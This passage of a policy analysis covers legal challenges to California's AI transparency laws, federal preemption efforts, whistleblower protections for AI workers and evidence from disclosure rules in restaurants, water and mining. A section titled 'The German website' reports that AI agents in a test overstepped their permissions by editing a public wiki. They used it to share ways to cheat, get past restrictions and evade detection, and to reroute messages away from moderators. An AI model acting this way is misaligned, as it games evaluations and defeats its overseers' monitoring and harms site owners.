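The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, but companies must still print ingredients on food and warnings on medicines. Courts reconcile this right with labeling requirements by applying different tests to different kinds of speech.

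| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Compelled commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* (1980), or intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
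| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

California wants the court to apply *Zauderer*, and xAI wants strict scrutiny. Judge Bernal applied *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test. He might have been inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires, but the Supreme Court has rarely applied that test outside misleading advertising. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), argues in a brief supporting California that the Ninth Circuit has already refused to limit *Zauderer* to misleading advertising, including in a 2019 case about a Berkeley rule for mobile-phone shops.

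Before choosing between the first two tests, a court has to decide whether a training-data summary is commercial speech. xAI defines commercial speech narrowly, as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and a summary posted under legal compulsion doesn't propose one. But the nonprofit's brief points out that many familiar product disclosures wouldn't be commercial speech under that definition either, since food companies don't want to advertise their saturated fat. The brief adds that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients in their trade-secret argument.

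Bernal thought the summaries were commercial because they help people choose between products. A user might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. xAI contends that California's real aim is to influence the output of xAI's models by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal found no sign of this in the statute. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

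The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, also supports the law. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control access to information about their systems, and that disclosure helps people make decisions as citizens as well as consumers. The point about citizens is awkward for California's lawyers, because a disclosure looks less like a product label the more it serves political debate.

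### What earlier rulings mean for SB 53

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against part of AB 587, a California transparency law for social media. The law required companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but said that making a company explain whether and how it moderated those categories would reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting requirement probably failed it.

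The same court made a similar distinction on 9 November 2026, in a challenge to two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court blocked the requirements to report emissions elsewhere in the supply chain and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, because they probably violate the First Amendment. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the decision a partial victory for the business groups that sued.

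At the January hearing, the judges looked for a boundary between standardised data and narrative that depends on a company's judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure, so some of its provisions are more likely than others to survive a legal challenge. No court has ruled on them, so the ratings in this table are estimates.

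| SB 53 requirement | Nearest comparison | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses of a model | Product labels | Low |
| Basic facts of a critical safety incident, sent to the state | A company's report of its own emissions | Fairly low |
| Safety framework | Partly terms of service, partly the explanations in *X Corp.* | Moderate |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Climate-risk reports | Highest |

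A developer could argue that the seriousness of catastrophic AI risk is disputed, and that SB 53 forces it to discuss the subject in categories the state chose. California could reply that the company writes the assessment in its own words and can conclude that the risk is tiny. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to state political views. Tests can partly determine, for example, whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

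Courts have sometimes let governments require companies to disclose their reasons as well as facts. The nonprofit's brief cites a 2023 decision in which another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, rejected a free-speech challenge to a federal rule that would have required companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares. The court later struck down the rule for other reasons.

SB 53 aims to prevent mass deaths, which is a much stronger state interest than helping shoppers. But that aim also makes the required disclosures harder to defend as commercial speech, which usually concerns a product and its buyers. A catastrophe mostly harms bystanders, and SB 53's internal-use summaries cover models that may never be sold. If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would also have to explain why it needed disclosure instead of, for example, a direct requirement to make models safe.

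SB 53 is better protected than AB 2013 against trade secret challenges. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from public documents and keeps them out of the government's published reports, which makes a takings claim harder. The redactions also make the documents less useful to readers.

The Supreme Court may change the legal tests before these questions are settled. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain price increases. All three judges rejected the companies' takings claim, but Judge Bea dissented on free speech, arguing that the law compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny (Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025)). The companies have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and decide whether correcting "information asymmetries" about a product is enough to justify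 a reporting requirement, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect their trade secrets to stay secret (SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026)).

On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its opinion on the drug companies' challenge to the Oregon law. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the court hears about 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it makes this request. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, opposes the law and compares it to corporate espionage. xAI filed a brief supporting the drug companies, warning that if Oregon wins, governments could demand any information they think consumers might find interesting.

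A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI wouldn't bind courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits, but a Supreme Court ruling would. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich, one of the lawyers behind the nonprofit's brief, expects California to win. But if the court upheld AB 2013 under intermediate scrutiny rather than the lenient test, companies would have better grounds to challenge other disclosure laws.

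### Obeying AB 2013 without revealing much

xAI describes AB 2013 as a serious threat to its secrets, but the law may be too weak to reveal many. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and lists broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model learned from a particular drawing can't find out from that.

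Shen and colleagues argue that a developer could answer every question in the law and still leave the public's main concerns unresolved. California cites bias as a reason for the law, for example. But a developer can correct for unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight, or produce a biased model from representative data, so users can't tell from a description of the dataset how the model will treat them.

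Outsiders also can't easily check the description by questioning the model. A model may have learned from a book without ever reproducing a passage, so failing to extract the text doesn't prove that the developer left the book out of the training data. Questioning the model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned.

The lack of a standard form makes comparison even harder. Shen and colleagues note that California's earlier privacy notices also had no common format, and that critics called them "functionally useless". The EU's template for training-data summaries at least requires developers to answer the same questions in the same order.

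Enforcement could improve matters a little. The California Department of Justice has asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI. But Shen and colleagues warn that policing disclosures can take staff away from pursuing worse conduct. They want legislators to name one responsible agency, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation, none of which AB 2013 does.

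This weakness could also hurt California in court. Under *Central Hudson*, the state must show that the law directly advances its interest, and xAI can cite vague summaries as evidence that the law doesn't. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful, but it would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary, but he acknowledged that later evidence might show the benefit to be small.

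### The federal attempt to displace state laws

Federal law can preempt, or override, a state disclosure law even if that law satisfies the First Amendment. Congress has twice considered doing this for AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried to revive the idea in the annual defence bill at the end of the year, but failed.

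Trump then signed the executive order of 11 December 2025, which created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed officials to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. xAI makes this First Amendment argument against AB 2013, and it could also be used against SB 53.

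But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. Opponents of California's climate laws could at least argue that the federal Clean Air Act displaced them. Congress has passed no comparable statute on frontier AI, so SB 53 has little to conflict with.

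The department could instead argue that California is regulating business in other states, which the Constitution limits. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise most of the pigs elsewhere. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside the state.

The administration has gone to court against one state AI law, Colorado's. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it. The law mainly addresses discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Trump's order had criticised it by name. There is no public sign of a similar federal suit against the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois.

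The order hasn't stopped states from legislating either. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The threat may have influenced some of the drafting, since New York's final text moved much closer to California's, but Hochul had her own objections to the original bill. All three laws remain intact so far, though companies still have to plan for the possibility that Congress or a court will remove them.

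### What Washington has instead

The federal government's main alternative to state laws is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems that outperform humans. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

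The accord would give an auditor access to information that a company now keeps to itself, a year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin. But the company hires the auditor, and no statute penalises a company that misses the deadline or ignores the findings. The announcement also doesn't guarantee that the results will be public. The voluntary commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 had the same weakness, and many companies published little to show they were keeping them.

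Under the accord, SpaceX has agreed to let auditors in, while its subsidiary xAI is contesting a duty to publish a general summary of its data. These positions don't conflict legally, because the First Amendment restricts what a government can compel, not what a company can agree to. Letting auditors in also differs from publishing because auditors can keep what they learn confidential.

The press has also reported an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, which the agency normally keeps confidential, and can sue over deceptive claims. It could treat a false public promise about safety much as California does in its lawsuit against OpenAI. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order. The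 FTC also has no standing right to be told about dangerous models, so it must already know enough to start asking.

Congress could create such a right. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy information on request, including code, training data and model weights. Developers couldn't release an advanced model without complying, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The department would learn far more than Cal OES does under SB 53, though the public might not learn much more.

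Anthropic has proposed a milder bill, a confidential draft of which it had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Outside evaluators would receive information about a developer's models but wouldn't need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates told The Next Web that the draft was weaker than the main safety bill already before Congress. Their criticism suggests that the main bill would put evaluators under closer government control and give officials more freedom to act on what they learn.

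Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from arbitrary decisions. But the developer holds most of the evidence about an unreleased model, and it is difficult to prove that a danger is "imminent" when nobody has seen it before. By the time the government could prove it, the model might already have escaped or been stolen.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. After advocates objected, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A clause that displaced only duplicate reporting would save companies some paperwork, while a broader one could remove SB 53's public frameworks, New York's power to make rules and Illinois's audits. Congress has little time to act, because bills it hasn't passed lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors then have to introduce them again.

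### One national rule or several state ones

Developers sell the same model in every state, so in practice the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country, even though people outside California, for example, didn't elect its legislators. A federal agency could also combine incident reports with classified intelligence and use the government's specialist testers, resources no state office can match. These are good reasons to want a national regulator for a model that might help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon.

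The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is less persuasive for frontier models, since the three existing laws are so similar. Their differences are useful because Illinois will test compulsory audits and New York will test rulemaking, so Congress could later choose between them based on evidence.

State enforcement also offers some protection if the federal government chooses not to act. Bonta could investigate OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for the federal government. If Congress preempted the state laws and passed a weak statute, or left enforcement to an agency with no interest in the subject, nobody else could step in. The safest course would be for Congress to displace state duties only where a federal duty of similar strength has already taken effect. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states add to it, but developers would still have to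 follow several sets of rules.

A national law would solve the preemption problem but wouldn't answer xAI's objections, because the First Amendment and the ban on uncompensated takings bind Congress as well as the states. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that a broad victory for xAI would close off "a whole avenue of public transparency" that Congress is also considering. If the Supreme Court issued such a ruling, Congress couldn't reverse it with an ordinary statute. Governments would then have to rely more on voluntary agreements, or regulate what developers do instead of what they publish. For example, they could require tests and safeguards before release, which a company that objects to describing its data might well find more intrusive than disclosure.

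## Employees and journalists as sources

Voluntary agreements and weak laws let a company decide what outsiders learn, and some of its staff may disagree with the decision. A 2024 dispute over the papers OpenAI gave departing employees to sign did much to bring about the laws that now protect AI workers who speak up.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it, Piper wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

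Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

Vox then obtained internal documents that made this harder to believe. One letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity, according to an extract on the blog mhlakhani (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed it. Business Insider recounts that Altman had signed the founding documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and that these documents gave the company wide power over that equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read those passages, but the threat was clearly company policy.

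OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting former employees to release them from the ban on criticism and confirm that their equity was safe. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a court to hear their argument that the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission, according to Fortune (2025). This would have been much riskier for them under the old agreements.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI workers published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the technology. Robins-Early reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. The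 Hill reports that they asked companies to drop any agreement that banned criticism over risk and to support a culture of open criticism.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, described the equity threat to a Senate committee that September. The following year, Senator Chuck Grassley cited the chilling effect of AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements when he promoted a federal whistleblower bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

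### Who may report what, and to whom

California now protects AI workers in two ways, and Grassley's bill would add a third.

| Protection | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Every employee | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | A government agency, or someone in the company who can investigate |
| SB 53's own section | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if no law is broken | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who can investigate |
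| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | AI workers, though possibly not contracted evaluators | AI security vulnerabilities and violations | Congress, the Justice Department or the worker's own boss |

The general whistleblower law became much more useful once SB 53 gave developers specific duties. A programmer with no safety role can now report to the attorney general that the company ignored its framework or hid a reportable incident. Employees need reasonable cause for what they believe, but they don't have to be right.

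SB 53 is less clear about who may report a danger that does not violate the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law's definition of a covered employee probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to the few who deal with catastrophic risk. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, so a protected warning might lead to no action.

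Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports from these employees. The company has to update the employee who reported every month and inform its directors and officers every quarter, so managers can't easily suppress a complaint. But when only a small team is allowed to use the channel, a manager can probably guess who wrote a report, and the Institute notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid trying to find out.

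An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to the law firm Steptoe, the employee can seek a court order and legal costs, and after an initial showing of retaliation, the developer must prove that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof matters because the developer holds most of the evidence about why it fired someone. The state's penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules.

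The federal bill would give workers who suffer retaliation their jobs back and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it on 15 May 2025 and sent it to the Senate's health and labour committee. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed no further activity more than a year later, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, consider the bill strong but want it to cover contracted evaluators and reports of violations of state AI laws. Unless it covers state laws, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 might have to rely on California's protections alone.

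In Europe, people who work with developers can report directly to the AI Office. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which matters in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. In some emergencies, it protects people who go public. These protections may not help much if an American company fires someone in San Francisco.

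No reports made through SB 53's channels, or retaliation lawsuits brought under its whistleblower section, seem to have become public. The reports are confidential, so people may have used the channels without the public knowing. The attorney general's first anonymised summary, due in 2027, may indicate whether they have.

### What the late amendments removed

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press compared the 2 and 5 September 2025 versions and found that legislators had replaced dozens of lines with narrower language. It concluded that federal law gives workers in aviation, car manufacturing and railways much better protection than SB 53 provides, because it covers contractors and reports of any safety hazard.

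As the newspaper notes, the amendments removed protection for contractors, who do much of the industry's red-teaming, so they excluded some of the people most likely to notice a dangerous ability. But SB 53 does offer some protection before harm occurs, contrary to the newspaper's comparison. A covered employee may report a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and any employee may report that a developer has violated its framework.

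Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, but its high threshold still forces people to guess. For example, an employee who expects a lawful practice to kill 49 people in one incident falls just short of the threshold. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI says can cover significant harm to even one person.

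Wiener defended SB 53's protection as "a very bold new step" because it covers some reports of dangers that break no law. California already protected such reports by health-care workers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the newspaper that if too many people qualified, more of them would use the protection unfairly. He also said companies had reasonable concerns about trade secrets and being "dragged in public".

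Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to deny whistleblower protection to a contractor who wants to warn the attorney general. An employee with a grudge could reveal a valuable training method in a safety complaint, but protected reports go to officials or managers, and the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

The law also only partly deals with the threat that started the debate, that companies would take back employees' equity. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it protects pay and benefits but doesn't mention taking back equity. Steptoe notes that employees can sue over unlawful restrictions on reporting, so a company probably couldn't use equity to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. The law doesn't give the same protection to someone who wants to criticise the company in public.

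### The German website

In late August 2026, researchers were searching the internet for signs of AI agents acting without permission. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Moderators had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history.

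OpenAI's agents seem to have been taking a test of web research. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they had web access and worked out that they could write to wikis as well as read them. From May, they used a wiki to exchange ways to cheat, get past restrictions and avoid detection. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, one agent posted the name of a backup page for the others.

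The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial but fairly strong. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The activity also stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

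The group gave its report exclusively to Reuters, which found people who knew what had happened inside the company. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (4 September 2026), two of them said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. Four said investigators who wanted a wider inquiry had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

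OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said it couldn't respond properly to the findings because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report in advance. The next day, it confirmed on X that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, but didn't explain what it had known or why it had waited.

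The EU's AI Act may have led OpenAI to disclose an incident to the European Commission, though not to the public. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Commission wouldn't tell reporters when the report had arrived. If it arrived before the Reuters story, the Act's confidential reporting system had worked at least in part, but the press may have prompted a later report.

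American officials had no equivalent report, because the incident fell outside SB 53. Representative Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague, Greg Casar, asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face breach. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal sent Altman a letter that drew heavily on press reports and the researchers' findings (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked for a list of every escape and every website the agents had used. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A senator's letter can't compel an answer, unlike the subpoena that California's attorney general served later that month.

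### Where leaks and reporting fall short

The German case combined two kinds of evidence that are rarely available together: edits that anyone could inspect, and accounts from insiders, who alone could say what OpenAI's managers knew. Outside researchers would have found nothing if the agents had stayed on the company's own network, as they did when they set up a message board on an OpenAI file-sharing service before the Hugging Face attack. Without the insiders' accounts, OpenAI might have claimed that it first learned of the incident from the press.

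Outside checks still left much uncertain. After the story came out, volunteers in the online group Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high-school chemistry wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that nobody had independently confirmed much of this or linked most of the new sites to any company. Experts can help reporters assess technical claims but don't always settle them. In the longer version of the Reuters story carried by Geo News (2026), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called the agents' tampering with the site a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed.

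The claims about resistance inside OpenAI are harder to check than the edits. They come from anonymous people, some of whom may have been on the losing side of an internal argument, and the company's denial can't be tested without its records either. Leaks also reach the public only when someone wants them to. When Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, the public learned what Anthropic was asking Congress for, but not what its rivals were asking for in private.

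The people who spoke to Reuters took a legal risk that SB 53 does little to reduce, because it doesn't explicitly protect disclosure to the press or the public. Reporting to the attorney general would have been safer only if they reasonably believed that OpenAI had broken the law or created a catastrophic danger, and it isn't obvious that the wiki incident involved either. Federal trade-secret law similarly gives immunity to people who tell the government or a lawyer in confidence about a suspected crime, but not to people who tell a reporter.

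Even a worker with a good legal case may not be able to afford to pursue it. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its AI ethics team, told the Senate in 2024 that a whistleblower stands alone against a rich company's lawyers. The San Francisco Public Press cites a Washington Post investigation that found former Meta employees had faced years of unemployment and financial hardship after exposing the company's conduct.

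Companies can also reward cooperative reporters with access. Reporters who depend on interviews and early looks at new products presumably feel some of the same pressure as evaluators such as METR. Reuters and the researchers avoided that pressure in this case by using public records and unofficial sources, but this gave OpenAI less chance to correct mistakes before publication.

### A letter the companies endorsed

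On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) explains that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and didn't ask anyone to do so immediately. Some news reports nevertheless described the statement as a call for a slowdown.

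The "right to warn" letter of 2024 had thirteen signatories, almost half of them anonymous. The later letter was signed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore hardly an act of dissent for employees of those two companies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the leaders who had signed could simply stop. The signatories answered that no company or country would slow down alone.

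More than a thousand employees of AI companies warned in an open letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the leading developers believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The letter is useful evidence of how widely people at the companies shared this fear. But the employees gave no test results to support it, described no undisclosed incidents and didn't say how much of their companies' research AI was already doing, so outsiders couldn't use the letter to check whether they were right.

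Resignations have much the same limitation. Mission Local reported that an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over safety in September 2026, after the company's lead safeguards researcher left in February. Leaving a well-paid job is better evidence of sincere concern than signing a letter the employer supports, but a former employee still bound by confidentiality may not be able to explain what caused that concern.

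## What disclosure rules did in other industries

Disclosure rules for frontier AI are recent, but those for restaurants, mines and hospitals have existed long enough for economists to measure some of their effects. Illness or accidents may fall after a disclosure rule for other reasons, such as better equipment, stricter inspections or luck. The best studies therefore compare two similar groups, only one of which had to disclose, and check whether the gap between them changed when the rule began. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the gap would have stayed the same without the rule. That assumption seems to have failed in the most famous study of this kind.

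### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had known little about the results.

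*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported three effects of restaurant grade cards. Where restaurants had to display the cards, average inspection scores rose by 5.3 percent. Compared with before the cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent.

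The higher scores are weak evidence on their own, because inspectors may have become more generous. Once the cards appeared, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were ignoring violations to help restaurants that had just missed it. The claim that restaurants had become cleaner therefore rested heavily on hospital admissions, since inspectors had no influence over hospital records.

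Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles in 1998. They rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California, which had no new rule, a difference of 16.5 percentage points. Something else might have caused the drop, such as hospitals admitting people less readily, so Jin and Leslie also looked at admissions for digestive illnesses that don't come from food. These rose by 2.9 percent in Los Angeles, so a general drop in admissions couldn't explain the result. The 20 percent estimate comes from a statistical model they fitted to monthly data from 57 postal areas.

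All this assumes that, without the cards, foodborne illness would have followed the same path in Los Angeles as in the rest of the state. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader tested this assumption in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using 26 years of hospital data where Jin and Leslie had used five. They found that a salmonella outbreak, mainly from contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s and was subsiding when the cards were introduced. Northern California had largely escaped it. In neighbouring Orange County, which doesn't grade restaurants, the reported salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles.

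Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None of them had, but the model showed an "effect" of about the same size as in Los Angeles.

These counties then became the comparison group because they had been through the same outbreak. The table shows the change in average admissions after the cards arrived, in log points, which are close to percentages.

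| Hospital admissions | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −19 | −19 | 0 |
| Other digestive illness | +8 | +9 | −1 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the effect of the cards, which is +2 before rounding and not statistically different from zero. Ho and colleagues also found that the original equation wrongly forced both kinds of illness to follow a single trend in the comparison area. With Southern California as the comparison, that flaw alone turns an effect of about zero into an apparent fall of 28 points.

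In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie conceded that the fall in foodborne illness was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, though it was still large compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none, and salmonella had been falling for years before the grade cards began, so the outbreak is the better explanation. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on scores and revenue. The grades probably influenced where people ate, but there is little good evidence that they reduced illness.

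Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grades since 2003 by the time this correction came. Officials and commentators cited the illness result in 61 percent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### Water reports and mine records

Since 1998, American water suppliers have had to produce an annual report on contaminants and violations. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it to them, while smaller ones can publish it in a newspaper or, if very small, supply it on request. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used this difference to study 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Violations fell by 30 to 44 percent at utilities that had to mail their reports, relative to those that didn't have to.

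A national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), supports the general result. It matched water systems on either side of each size threshold and estimated that disclosure reduced health-related violations by about 33 percent, an effect that lasted at least four years. How the reports reached customers made little consistent difference.

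Customers probably weren't the main cause of the effect. They can't switch supplier, and the effect was no larger in rich areas or in places with particular politics. The reports aren't easy to use either. A review of 268 of them, described in the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities' consumer confidence reports*, found poor scores regardless of the utility's size. Baker and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that utilities learned about their own problems by measuring and reporting. They inferred this from the explanations they could rule out, because they had no data on what happened inside the utilities.

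They also couldn't check whether utilities had timed their water samples to avoid detecting violations, as earlier research had found in Massachusetts. Auditors also estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health-related violations to the federal government. The water may therefore have improved less than the figures suggest.

Investors seem to have mattered more in mining. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include mine-safety violations in their financial reports. The mine-safety regulator had already published the same records on its website for ten years, so any effect had to come from bringing them to the attention of new readers.

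*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016), an early version of a study published in 2017, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners weren't registered. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent. Some of the safety gains might have come from public anger over the disaster, if it put more pressure on well-known companies, but a law that followed similar disasters in 2006 and applied to every mine had affected both groups alike. Share prices fell by 0.41 percent on average when a company announced an order over an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings.

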